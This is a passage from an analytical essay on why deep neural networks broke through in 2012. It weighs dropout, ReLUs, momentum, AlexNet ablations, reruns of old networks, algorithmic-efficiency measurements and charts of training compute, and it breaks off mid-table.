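A standard remedy for overfitting is to train many networks and average their predictions, but this took too long when training one network took most of a week. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) presented dropout as an approximation that requires much less computation. With N neurons that can each be on or off, there are 2^N possible networks, all sharing the same weights, and each training example uses a different one. For testing, the researchers switched all the neurons on and halved their outgoing weights, since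 twice as many were active as in training. The result is close to an average over all the possible networks.

Dropout lowered the error on every task they reported:

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| TIMIT speech sounds | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Reuters news articles, 50 topics | 31.1% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet 2010 contest set, top-1 | 48.6% | 42.4% |

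The ImageNet result matters most for explaining 2012. The network was an early relative of AlexNet with five convolutional layers. Without dropout, it did slightly worse than the best Fisher vector system, which had a top-1 error of 45.7%. Adding dropout to a single layer made it clearly better than that system. Hinton later estimated that dropout helped by about one percent. That fits the CIFAR-10 result, but his paper reported a gain of six points on ImageNet.

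The finished AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% on the same test set, 4.9 points lower than this earlier network. If AlexNet had not used dropout and the other improvements had helped just as much, its error would have been about 44%, and it would have beaten the Fisher vector system by about two points instead of eight. A win that small probably would not have made most of the field change its methods within a year.

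This estimate may exaggerate the importance of dropout. Hinton and colleagues tried many designs, chose the one that worked best with dropout, and then measured how badly it did without it. A team that didn't know about dropout would have chosen a different network, probably a smaller one that overfitted less. Even so, the dropout paper appeared only in July 2012, so a team that entered a similar network in 2010 or 2011 might well have only matched the Fisher vector systems. This suggests that training methods partly explain why the success came in 2012.

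### What the old neurons could do with better settings

A year after AlexNet, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues tested whether the old sigmoid networks had really been as hard to train as believed. They used autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. These had 7 to 11 layers, which put them among the deepest networks with published results at the time.

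They changed two things. One was the starting weights. They connected each neuron to only 15 randomly chosen neurons in the layer below, so that its total input would not grow with the size of that layer and saturate it. The other was momentum, which makes each change to the weights depend partly on the previous changes:

v ← μv − ε × gradient
w ← w + v

The velocity v builds up in directions where the gradient keeps pointing the same way, so the weights move faster across long, gentle slopes. The constant μ sets how much of the old velocity remains after each step. The best results came from raising μ gradually to 0.99 or more during training. The team also used a variant by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, which computes the gradient at the point the weights would reach if the existing velocity carried them forward.

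| Images | Reconstruction error without momentum | Best error with Nesterov's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 |
| Digits | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 |

The starting weights were just as important. On the curves, doubling them raised the error only from 0.074 to 0.083, but halving them raised it to 16. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor starting weights.

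This is some of the best evidence that the field missed an opportunity. Momentum dates from 1964 and Nesterov's version from 1983, and choosing larger starting weights did not require a new chip. According to the paper, researchers studied momentum a good deal in the 1990s but lost interest because theory suggested it would not help in the last stage of training. However, most of the work of training a deep network comes before that stage.

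But discovering this by experiment would have been slow on the machines of the time. Each of the 2013 runs made 750,000 updates with 200 images each, for a total of 150 million images. LeCun's workstation processed about 168,000 images in three days in 1989, so one such run would have taken seven years, even with LeCun's much smaller network. Shorter runs might have shown that the starting weights mattered, but researchers would still have needed many of them to find good settings. The 2013 experiments also measured only how well the networks reconstructed their training images, so they don't show that a sigmoid network would have recognised new photographs as well as AlexNet did.

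### What AlexNet's designers measured

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports several ablations. To test the ReLU, the AlexNet team trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until its training error fell to 25%. The network reached that point six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh. The team chose the best step size for each version separately, which makes the comparison fair, and warned that the speedup depends on the network's design. In their contest slides, they simply rated tanh "very bad (slow to train)" and the ReLU "very good (quick to train)".

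If the factor of six also applied to AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. Cireşan's group estimated that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in a decade, so a sixfold speedup equals about two and a half to four years of hardware progress. That is a substantial gain from one simple formula, but a team willing to wait longer could have trained the network without it.

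The other ablations measured the effect on the ImageNet error. The table shows how many percentage points each change added:

| Change to AlexNet | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | – |
| Use one GPU and half the filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Test on one patch of each image instead of averaging over ten | 1.5 | 1.3 |
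| Remove response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Train without shifting the colours | over 1 | – |
| Use pooling areas that do not overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Response normalisation reduces a neuron's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same position. The comparison slightly understates the value of the second GPU, because the one-GPU network had as many filters in its last convolutional layer as the two-GPU network. Removing a convolutional layer reduced accuracy even though each one contained no more than 1% of the network's parameters, so depth helped for some reason other than the number of weights.

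AlexNet would still have won if any one of these six features had been removed, but it may have needed most of them. Its top-1 error was about eight points lower than that of the best Fisher vector system, and removing all six would have raised its error by about that much if their effects added up.

The 1.6-point improvement in top-5 error from training first on the whole of ImageNet is harder to interpret, because that network also had an extra convolutional layer. Since removing a layer raised top-1 error by about two points, the extra layer may account for much of the gain.

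The paper has no ImageNet figures for the features the team described as most important. It gives the ReLU's speed on a small dataset, but not how much dropout or the random patches and mirror images lowered the error.

### Changing one thing at a time on ImageNet

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) filled many of these gaps in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. They used CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, with images 128 pixels square and half as many neurons in two of the fully connected layers. This reduced training to about a day on one GPU, so they could run dozens of experiments. They checked that the smaller images did not change the ranking of three well-known network designs.

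Their results are top-1 accuracy, the share of images that the network gets right with its first guess, so higher numbers are better:

| Change to the network or its training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 800,000 training images instead of 1.2 million | 43.8% |
| Average pooling instead of max pooling | 43.5% |
| Half as many filters | 41.6% |
| Grey images instead of colour | 41.3% |
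| Tanh instead of ReLU | 40.1% |
| Wrong labels on 32% of the training images | 40.1% |
| 400,000 training images | 39.3% |
| No activation function | 38.9% |
| 200,000 training images | 30.5% |
| A quarter as many filters | 25.6% |
| Sigmoid instead of ReLU | did not train |

Going back to tanh lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. If AlexNet had lost the same amount, its top-1 error would have been about 44.5%, still slightly better than the best Fisher vector result. Judging by the results for smaller datasets, removing five-eighths of the training images would have lowered accuracy by about as much. Shrinking the dataset to a sixth, or the network to a quarter of its width, lowered accuracy much more.

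The size of each cut is arbitrary, so these results don't show that data mattered about twice as much as the ReLU. If Mishkin and colleagues had cut the training set no further than 800,000 images, data would have looked less important than the choice between two kinds of pooling.

The same is true of computing power, though the effect also depends on how one reduces it. Making every layer narrower by a factor of √2 roughly halves the arithmetic, because each layer then has fewer filters and fewer inputs, and it lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. In a separate test, with a better schedule for reducing the step size, halving the number of training steps lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Halving the number of images lowered it by 4.6 points. For modest cuts, the network was more sensitive to a shortage of images than of computation. With larger cuts, the difference nearly disappeared. Accuracy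 was 31.8% with about an eighth of the arithmetic and 30.5% with a sixth of the images.

The shortages of data and computing power in earlier decades were far greater than any of these cuts. CIFAR-10 had about a twenty-fourth as many training images as the contest, and the graphics card that Steinkraus and his co-authors used in 2005 was about 700 times slower than AlexNet's two. Replacing the ReLU with tanh, however, fully restores what researchers used in the 1990s. The experiments therefore probably understate how much the lack of data and computing power held networks back, compared with the lack of the ReLU.

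These experiments do not test the older training methods as a whole. The tanh network still used dropout, and its starting weights came from a 2015 method that rescales each layer until its outputs have a standard variance. Without these, it would probably have done worse. On the other hand, Mishkin and colleagues gave every network the same number of training steps. If tanh mainly learns more slowly, more steps might have recovered some of the seven points.

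The sigmoid's failure also depended on the rest of the system. In the basic network, its error never began to fall. When Mishkin and colleagues added batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals between layers during training, the sigmoid network reached 47.5%, slightly better than the basic network with ReLUs. The sigmoid network could therefore represent what it needed to learn, and the difficulty was in training it.

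### Why the credit can't be divided neatly

Nair and Hinton's results on NORB show why it is hard to say how much each ingredient contributed. Adding both ReLUs and pre-training to the older network lowered its error by 6.5 points, from 23.0% to 16.5%. If the ReLUs are added first, they account for 5.2 points and pre-training for 1.3. If pre-training is added first, it accounts for 4.3 points and the ReLUs for 2.2. Both divisions are correct because the two techniques partly solved the same problem.

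Method, data and computing power overlap in the same way. The ReLU is a training method, but in AlexNet it mainly saved computation. With tanh, the team could have trained the same network by waiting several times as long or using several times as many GPUs.

Data augmentation is also a training method, one that substitutes for additional photographs. It added almost no time to AlexNet's training, because the CPU made the altered images while the GPUs trained on the previous batch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Cireşan's group, small shifts of the images reduced the error by more than eight percentage points. Crediting augmentation's contribution to "algorithms" hides the fact that it was needed because there were too few images.

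Dropout uses extra computation to make up for a lack of data. Without it, the team could have trained AlexNet in about half the time, but would have needed either a smaller network or more training images. Dropout was practical because GPUs had made each training step fast. It would have been much harder to justify on a slower processor, where it would have lengthened training from one month to two.

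A shortage of data can even hide the value of a better method. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton pointed out that earlier researchers had tried a related function, the absolute value of tanh, on Caltech-101. With so few images, the main concern was preventing overfitting, so a function that made the network fit its training set faster was of little use. Faster learning matters much more for large networks trained on large datasets. This may help to explain why the ReLU came into use so late. Glorot and colleagues cite studies from 1996 and 1998 that used rectifying neurons in recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into the network, so researchers could already have tried the function in convolutional networks. But on the image collections of the time, it might not have looked like much of an improvement.

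## Reruns of the past with later methods

If the ReLU would not have looked like much of an improvement on the image collections of the 1990s, the same may be true of other later methods. One way to find out is to apply them to an old problem at its original size, as Andrej Karpathy did in 2022 with the smaller of the digit networks that LeCun's group trained in 1989.

### Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network

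The network had 9,760 parameters. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 images of handwritten digits, each 16 pixels square, and tested it on 2,007 others. The 23 passes through the training images took three days on the group's Sun workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

He could not copy the experiment exactly. He believes the original digits are lost, so he simulated them by randomly selecting the same number of images from MNIST, a later benchmark, and shrinking them. He also had to guess how the group chose the starting weights and some of the connections, because the 1989 paper is vague about both. His version misclassified 82 test digits and the original misclassified 102, so his digits may have been slightly easier. The fair baseline for his later results is therefore the 82 errors in his own version.

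He then added later methods one at a time, keeping each change when he made the next:

| Change | Passes | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Newer formula for the training error | 23 | 87 |
| Newer training algorithm, AdamW | 23 | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLUs instead of tanh | 80 | 32 |

With the newer error formula, the network learned every training digit but overfitted, doing slightly worse on the test. AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and keeps the weights small, helped a little. Most of the improvement came from shifting the images and from dropout. ReLUs alone made little difference at this size.

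Karpathy estimated that the final version would have needed almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. Extra passes over the data helped little without the later methods. But the largest single improvement, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the images by a pixel, which hardly depended on a discovery. Anyone in 1989 could have done it if they were willing to let the workstation run for about eight days.

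Karpathy also increased the training set about sevenfold, to 50,000 digits. The network then made 54 errors with the original method and 24 with the later methods added. The run with the original method required much more computation than in 1989, because it made 100 passes through the larger dataset and so processed about 30 times as many images. It would have taken the Sun workstation three months. The difference between 32 errors and 24 is small enough to be luck, and Karpathy chose his changes by looking at the same test digits, which makes the later methods look slightly better than they were.

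After these changes he ran out of easy improvements. He wrote that some well-known later techniques matter only in much larger networks. He also tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer type of image network, but it did worse than the convolutional network with about the same number of parameters and operations. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

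The rerun supports the view that 1989 hardware was too slow, but also suggests that better methods could have cut the error rate by about 60% on nearly the same hardware. However, neural networks already read digits well enough for commercial use in the 1990s, and that did not convince computer vision researchers. More accurate digit reading would probably not have changed many of their minds about using neural networks on photographs.

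### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less computation

For photographs, the best measurement comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They studied how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet on the ImageNet contest data. They trained each network until it was as accurate as their own copy of AlexNet, then calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image, the images per pass and the number of passes.

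| Network | Year | Passes needed | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | – |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 times |

By 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its traditional rate would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown credit several techniques, including batch normalisation, sparser connections between neurons and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They did not measure how much each contributed.

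Later architectures did not always reduce the compute needed to match AlexNet. VGG-11, a 2014 design, needed about 40% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, though it was more accurate by the end of its training.

The factor of 44 depends on some details of the method. The copy of AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the step size more smoothly for the later networks than for AlexNet, which often made those networks look two to four times as efficient. The target, a top-5 error of 20.9%, was slightly easier than the 18.2% a single AlexNet reached in 2012, though it would still have beaten the runner-up's 26.2% comfortably.

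### What a computer of the 2000s could have done

The measurement can be run backwards to ask when a computer could first have matched AlexNet with the methods of 2019. Dividing AlexNet's training compute by 44 gives about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. Counting EfficientNet's operations directly, with two FLOP per multiply-add and three times the work for training, gives nearly the same answer:

4 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 0.39 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP

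Suppose a desktop computer of the mid-2000s could sustain 5 billion FLOP/s:

1.2 × 10^16 ÷ (5 × 10^9) = 2.4 million seconds ≈ 28 days

At 5 billion FLOP/s, an ordinary desktop could have matched AlexNet in under a month, several years before the first ImageNet contest. But that speed is probably too high. The timings that Steinkraus and his co-authors published in 2005 imply only about 0.9 billion FLOP/s for a 3 GHz Pentium 4 running Intel's maths library. At that speed, the training would have taken about five months.

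The next table uses the slower figure and applies the same calculation to other machines:

| Machine | AlexNet | GoogLeNet (2014) | EfficientNet-b0 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260, 1989 | 60,000 years | 14,000 years | 1,400 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 5 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Pentium 4, 2005 | 17 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| Core i7-960, 2010 | 2 months | 2 weeks | 1.5 days |

All these times are underestimates. The most efficient networks save arithmetic partly by using sparse connections, so a processor does fewer calculations with each number it fetches from memory and tends to run further below its top speed.

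No known method would have let a 1989 workstation match AlexNet's results. In 2005, a Pentium 4 would have needed four years to match them with the best design from 2014, about ten months with the first version of ShuffleNet, from 2017, and about five months with EfficientNet.

This calculation favors the view that only better algorithms were missing, because it assumes that a researcher in 2005 already had the ImageNet photographs and a finished design. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, not the failed attempts that led to it. EfficientNet came from architecture search, in which a program trains and compares many candidate designs. A researcher who needed five months for each run could have tried two designs a year.

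The measurement also understates algorithmic progress because it begins with AlexNet. OpenAI's summary says that AlexNet itself represented a lot of progress, which Hernandez and Brown did not try to measure. They argue that the methods behind a new capability might save a factor of 100 or more compared with scaling up earlier methods, though this is only a guess. The measurement therefore leaves out the years before 2012, which matter most for explaining the date.

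### Dividing the credit after 2012

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to separate methods, computing power and data using the published results of more than a hundred networks tested on ImageNet. They fitted a formula in which top-1 accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(training compute)

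D is the same kind of sum for the number of training images. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, plenty of computing power cannot fully make up for a shortage of data, or vice versa. The year terms capture any improvement that compute and data do not explain, which Erdil and Besiroglu count as algorithmic progress.

The credit each ingredient gets depends on the order in which the ingredients are added, as with Nair and Hinton's results on NORB. The analysis therefore used the Shapley value, which averages an ingredient's contribution over every possible order.

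| From AlexNet to | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |

ResNet-50 is a much deeper convolutional network from 2015, and the other two are later and far larger. In the first years after AlexNet, better methods contributed more than computing power, and later the two contributed about equally. This is evidence against the forecast that researchers could lower error rates just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

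This analysis is weak evidence about the role of data. ResNet-50 was trained on the same contest images as AlexNet, so the formula could not attribute any of the improvement to data. The low shares in the other rows are also a poor guide to the years before 2012, because all of these networks had at least a million labelled photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the formula may not work far outside the range of data and compute they fitted it to.

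The estimate that better methods halved the required compute every nine months is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time would cut the required compute by a factor of more than 600, but the interval allows anything from about ten to about two million. The rate is therefore too uncertain to date a hypothetical AlexNet in the 2000s.

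The choice of target explains part of the gap between nine months and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. A low target makes algorithms look less important, because an older method can reach it with some extra computing power but might need an enormous amount to reach a high one. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves in less than one month. AlexNet's accuracy was a low target by 2019, so the factor of 44 is a conservative estimate of progress on image recognition as a whole, though it is still the right figure for estimating when someone could have matched AlexNet.

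Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Karpathy's rerun as a case where better methods cut the error rate without more compute. That is wrong, because his training time almost quadrupled.

### How many photographs later networks need

Later methods also need fewer labelled images. Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained networks on random samples of the contest's training set. They began with ordinary training from labels, using ResNet-200, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They adjusted its depth and training settings for small samples and used a great deal of data augmentation. In a second set of experiments, a different network first learned from all the contest photographs without their labels. The table gives the top-5 errors:

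| Share of labels | Labelled images | Labels only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,000 | 55.9% | 21.7% |
| 2% | 26,000 | 40.1% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 64,000 | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 128,000 | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 1.28 million | 4.8% | 3.5% |

ResNet-200 trained on a tenth of the photographs had a lower error rate than a single AlexNet (18.2%). When trained on a twentieth, it did slightly better than the 2012 runner-up (26.2%), which had learned from the full set. So a researcher with the methods of 2019 could have matched AlexNet with about 100,000 labelled photographs.

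Someone could have collected 128 good pictures of each class in the mid-2000s. At the success rate of the ImageNet searches, this would have required around 1,300 candidates per class, not much more than a search engine returned for one or two queries. Checking them would have taken a tenth of the work that the full contest set needed. With later methods, the shortage of images therefore looks much less serious for 2005, though not for 1995, when image search barely existed.

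A modern design does not guarantee a lower error than AlexNet's. *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* (2018) tested ResNet-18, one of the smaller ResNet networks, on 128,000 contest images and reports a top-5 accuracy of 71% to 73%, depending on the loss function. The corresponding error of at least 26.9% is worse than AlexNet's and slightly worse than that of the 2012 runner-up.

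A researcher in 2005 could have borrowed a later method to reduce either the computation or the number of photographs needed to match AlexNet, but these experiments do not show that one network could have reduced both. EfficientNet matched AlexNet in only four passes, but each pass used all 1.28 million photographs. ResNet-200 needed only a tenth of the photographs, but it does much more computation per image than AlexNet. Even ResNet-50, with a quarter as many layers as ResNet-200, does five times as many operations per image as AlexNet.

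The last column of the table partly vindicates Hinton's old hope of learning from unlabelled images. The network of Hénaff and colleagues learned to predict one part of a photograph from another by picking the right continuation out of a set that also contained wrong ones. After that, it needed only about 26,000 labels to beat AlexNet. But it still used more than a million photographs, which would have been hard to find in the 2000s. People had already sorted these photographs into 1,000 classes and removed bad search results, so they were much cleaner than a random collection from the web. The complete system had more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as AlexNet.

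### Whether better methods depend on computing power

Defenders of the hardware explanation can reply that the later methods also depended on computing power. The methods may help only large networks, in which case they would have been useless on a 2005 computer, or researchers may have been able to find them only by running many large experiments.

The best evidence that a method's benefit can depend on scale comes from language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate by Ho and others that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The total was still below 100-fold when they included improvements they had not tested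 themselves.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the benefits grew. Most of the improvements helped about equally at every size. The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that language researchers used before 2017, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute for 2023 on the trend line for notable models, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

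For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, about the size of the hypothetical run on a desktop of the 2000s, they estimate that the same decade of algorithmic progress may have contributed only a factor of 20, less than the 32 they assume for hardware. The figure for 2023 is much less certain, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and they had to extrapolate far beyond their own training runs.

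Other work supports the same conclusion. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained language models of two sizes and found that one group of methods made both up to 3.5 times as efficient. Methods from another group made the smaller model worse and gave the larger one no net benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that an AI system's capability equals the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute. It also considers the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms bring no further benefit until there is enough compute to use them. In that case, having the algorithms of 2019 in 2005 would have achieved little.

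However, Hernandez and Brown's result largely rebuts this objection for image recognition at AlexNet's level. EfficientNet matched AlexNet using about 10^16 FLOP, so its advantages did not require a large training run. GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of compute they plotted. Karpathy's network was thousands of times smaller than AlexNet but still benefited from dropout and shifted images. Some vision methods need scale, such as the vision transformer that failed in his rerun, but matching AlexNet does not require them.

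A stronger objection is that researchers needed large experiments to find the methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the computation behind 36 innovations used in two leading open language models. About half could have been developed with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

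Eight H100s would have been an enormous computer in the 2000s, though, with about 2,500 times the top speed of AlexNet's two graphics cards. The experiments in the paper that introduced AdamW, the training algorithm Karpathy used, took about 36 times as much compute as training AlexNet. These totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, but Barnett measured the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. People with slow computers would have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones earlier.

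A better test would give people the computers of the time without telling them what worked later. Hernandez and Brown considered a similar test, in which capable physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern methods would work on the same problems, but judged it too expensive. Karpathy knew in advance that dropout was worth trying. Together with the switch to ReLUs, it led to 11 fewer errors on the 2,007 test digits. Someone testing it on the same network in 1989 would have waited more than ten days for that run and could not have been sure that the improvement was more than luck.

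## Charts of training compute and how 2012 became their starting point

Charts of training compute record how much computation researchers used, rather than estimating how much they needed, as reruns of old experiments do. Many of these charts begin with AlexNet or bend sharply upwards in 2012. This custom comes mainly from *AI and Compute*, a May 2018 analysis by OpenAI. It reported that the training compute of the largest AI systems grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

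### How OpenAI chose and measured its systems

OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, count 15 systems in the analysis.

Because of the second condition, the chart shows the projects that used the most computation each year. OpenAI separately listed some important results that needed little computation, including the transformer, which took about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP in June 2017. AlphaGo Zero took about 20,000 times as much four months later. A chart of all influential systems would have risen much less steeply.

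OpenAI used the two methods described earlier for AlexNet, counting operations wherever it could. It confirmed most of the figures with the researchers involved and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Some estimates needed more guesswork. For Google's translation system, OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by about 32, because the commercial version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but made one pass instead of ten.

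OpenAI expressed its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet took 0.0058 of these units. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives AlphaGo Zero's figure as 1,860, so the rise was:

1,860 ÷ 0.0058 ≈ 320,000

In the trend that OpenAI fitted, training compute doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI divided this growth into stages. It treated the years before 2012 as a separate stage because few people then used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs because few laboratories could train on more. From 2014 to 2016, the largest runs used 10 to 100 GPUs. After that, new ways of splitting up the work and chips designed for neural networks allowed much larger runs.

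### The 2019 addendum and its two eras

In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its chart, starting with the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten of these older systems. The compute used to train them doubled about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and OpenAI concluded that there were "two distinct eras", with the faster one starting in about 2012. OpenAI described its estimates for the older systems as accurate only to an order of magnitude, since many early papers left out details of the computers used.

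The break falls in 2012 partly because of how OpenAI assembled the data. Its first collection began with AlexNet and its second ended in 2012, so the break is where the two collections meet. Ten systems in 53 years, or about one every five years, are too few to tell a break in 2012 from one in 2009 or 2010. OpenAI wrote that it was hard to draw a strong conclusion from these data alone.

The addendum also bears on the claim that the field neglected neural networks. OpenAI found that AI winters, periods when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, had little effect on the compute that learning systems used. The largest runs kept growing with the hardware even when neural networks were out of favour. But a list of ten headline results can't show how many people had stopped working on neural networks, or how many promising runs nobody attempted.

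### How the 2012 break spread

A month after the addendum, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, a yearly survey of the field, brought the finding to a much wider audience. It described a "structural break" in 2012, credited the finding to OpenAI, and compared the 300,000-fold increase since then with the sevenfold increase that a two-year doubling time would have produced. It did not mention that the earlier trend was based on only a few systems.

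Some writers changed the finding when they repeated it. The blog post *60 years of AI compute* (2019) called 2012 the "pivotal AI moment" and said compute had since increased by a factor of about ten million. The 3.4-month doubling trend would have produced roughly that increase by 2019 if it had continued, but no system had used nearly that much compute. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) wrote that "AI performance" had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards, but OpenAI had measured the computation used to train the systems, not their performance.

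AlexNet also became the usual point of comparison. In *AI and Compute*, a policy paper with the same title as OpenAI's analysis, Lohn and Musser (2022) reported that a 2020 model used 600,000 times as much computing power as the 2012 model "that first popularized deep learning". In *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, Giattino and Samborska date the change of pace to around 2010 but still use AlexNet for comparison. They calculate that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much computation 11 years later.

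### A larger sample and an earlier start

Sevilla and colleagues tested the two-era account on 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. A system qualified if it learned from data, improved on earlier results and was notable, for example because it had more than a thousand citations. It did not need to have used much compute. They estimated compute with OpenAI's methods, counted only the final training run and removed a few systems with unusually low estimates.

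They then fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale:

log(training compute) = a + b × year

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began to grow faster with deep learning, with no noticeable jump in its level. Compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every four to nine months afterwards. If compute had jumped in 2012, the later trend line would start well above the end of the earlier one. If only the growth rate had changed, the later line would be steeper but the two would meet.

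They also tried both dates for the start of the deep learning era:

| Start of the era | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 2012 | 19.6 months | 5.7 months |

The choice makes so little difference partly because it moves only seven systems between the groups. The data fit either date, and probably 2009 or 2013 as well.

AlexNet's training compute looks ordinary in this dataset. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has continued and enlarged it, estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about nine times the 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP used by a Johns Hopkins University language model exactly two years earlier, in September 2010. This growth amounts to a doubling every eight months, slightly slower than the later trend. By the same estimates, Google's network that learned from unlabelled images had used more, 6.0 × 10^17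 FLOP, two months before AlexNet.

The lack of a visible jump is fairly weak evidence that none occurred, because systems from the same months differed so much in compute. Epoch AI lists six systems from June to September 2012, and the largest used 140 times as much compute as the smallest. A sudden tenfold increase across the field could easily go unnoticed among such scattered points.

### The case for 2010

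In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues argue that 2010 fits the evidence better than 2012 as the start of the deep learning era. They look for earlier systems with three features that people associate with AlexNet: its size, its use of GPUs and its large lead over older methods.

Raina's group trained a network of 100 million parameters on a GPU in 2009, and Cireşan's group trained networks with nine hidden layers in 2010. The Johns Hopkins language model beat all its competitors on a test that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*. A convolutional network from Cireşan's group also won a traffic-sign recognition contest against teams using traditional methods.

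Their other argument comes from speech recognition. Hinton and two colleagues organised a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and by early 2012 four leading speech laboratories had written a joint paper on their "shared view" that deep networks would bring major advances. Speech researchers had therefore changed their minds before the ImageNet contest of September 2012.

One reason they give for 2010 is that training large models on GPUs was already common by then. This is doubtful, since OpenAI says it was uncommon before 2012. Both may be right about different groups. Several of the best-known neural networks of 2010 and 2011 ran on GPUs, but most machine learning researchers had not yet tried using GPUs.

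By 2010 a few laboratories were already getting very good results from deep networks on GPUs, but most computer vision researchers did not adopt this approach until they had seen AlexNet's result in 2012. There is therefore good reason to start a chart in 2010 if it is meant to show what was technically possible, or in 2012 if it is meant to show how the field behaved.

The clearest jump in Sevilla and colleagues' data comes later, at the end of 2015, when a group of systems beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo started using about a hundred times as much compute as others of the time. Sevilla and colleagues call this the start of a large-scale era, though they first picked out the group by eye and say they are not confident in the distinction. Later additions to the dataset weaken the distinction further. Epoch AI now lists a Google language model from December 2014 at 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP, close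 to the first AlphaGo's 3.8 × 10^20.

### Elevenfold or fourfold growth per year

Doubling times make the two studies look closer than they are. If compute doubles every T months, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/T):

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
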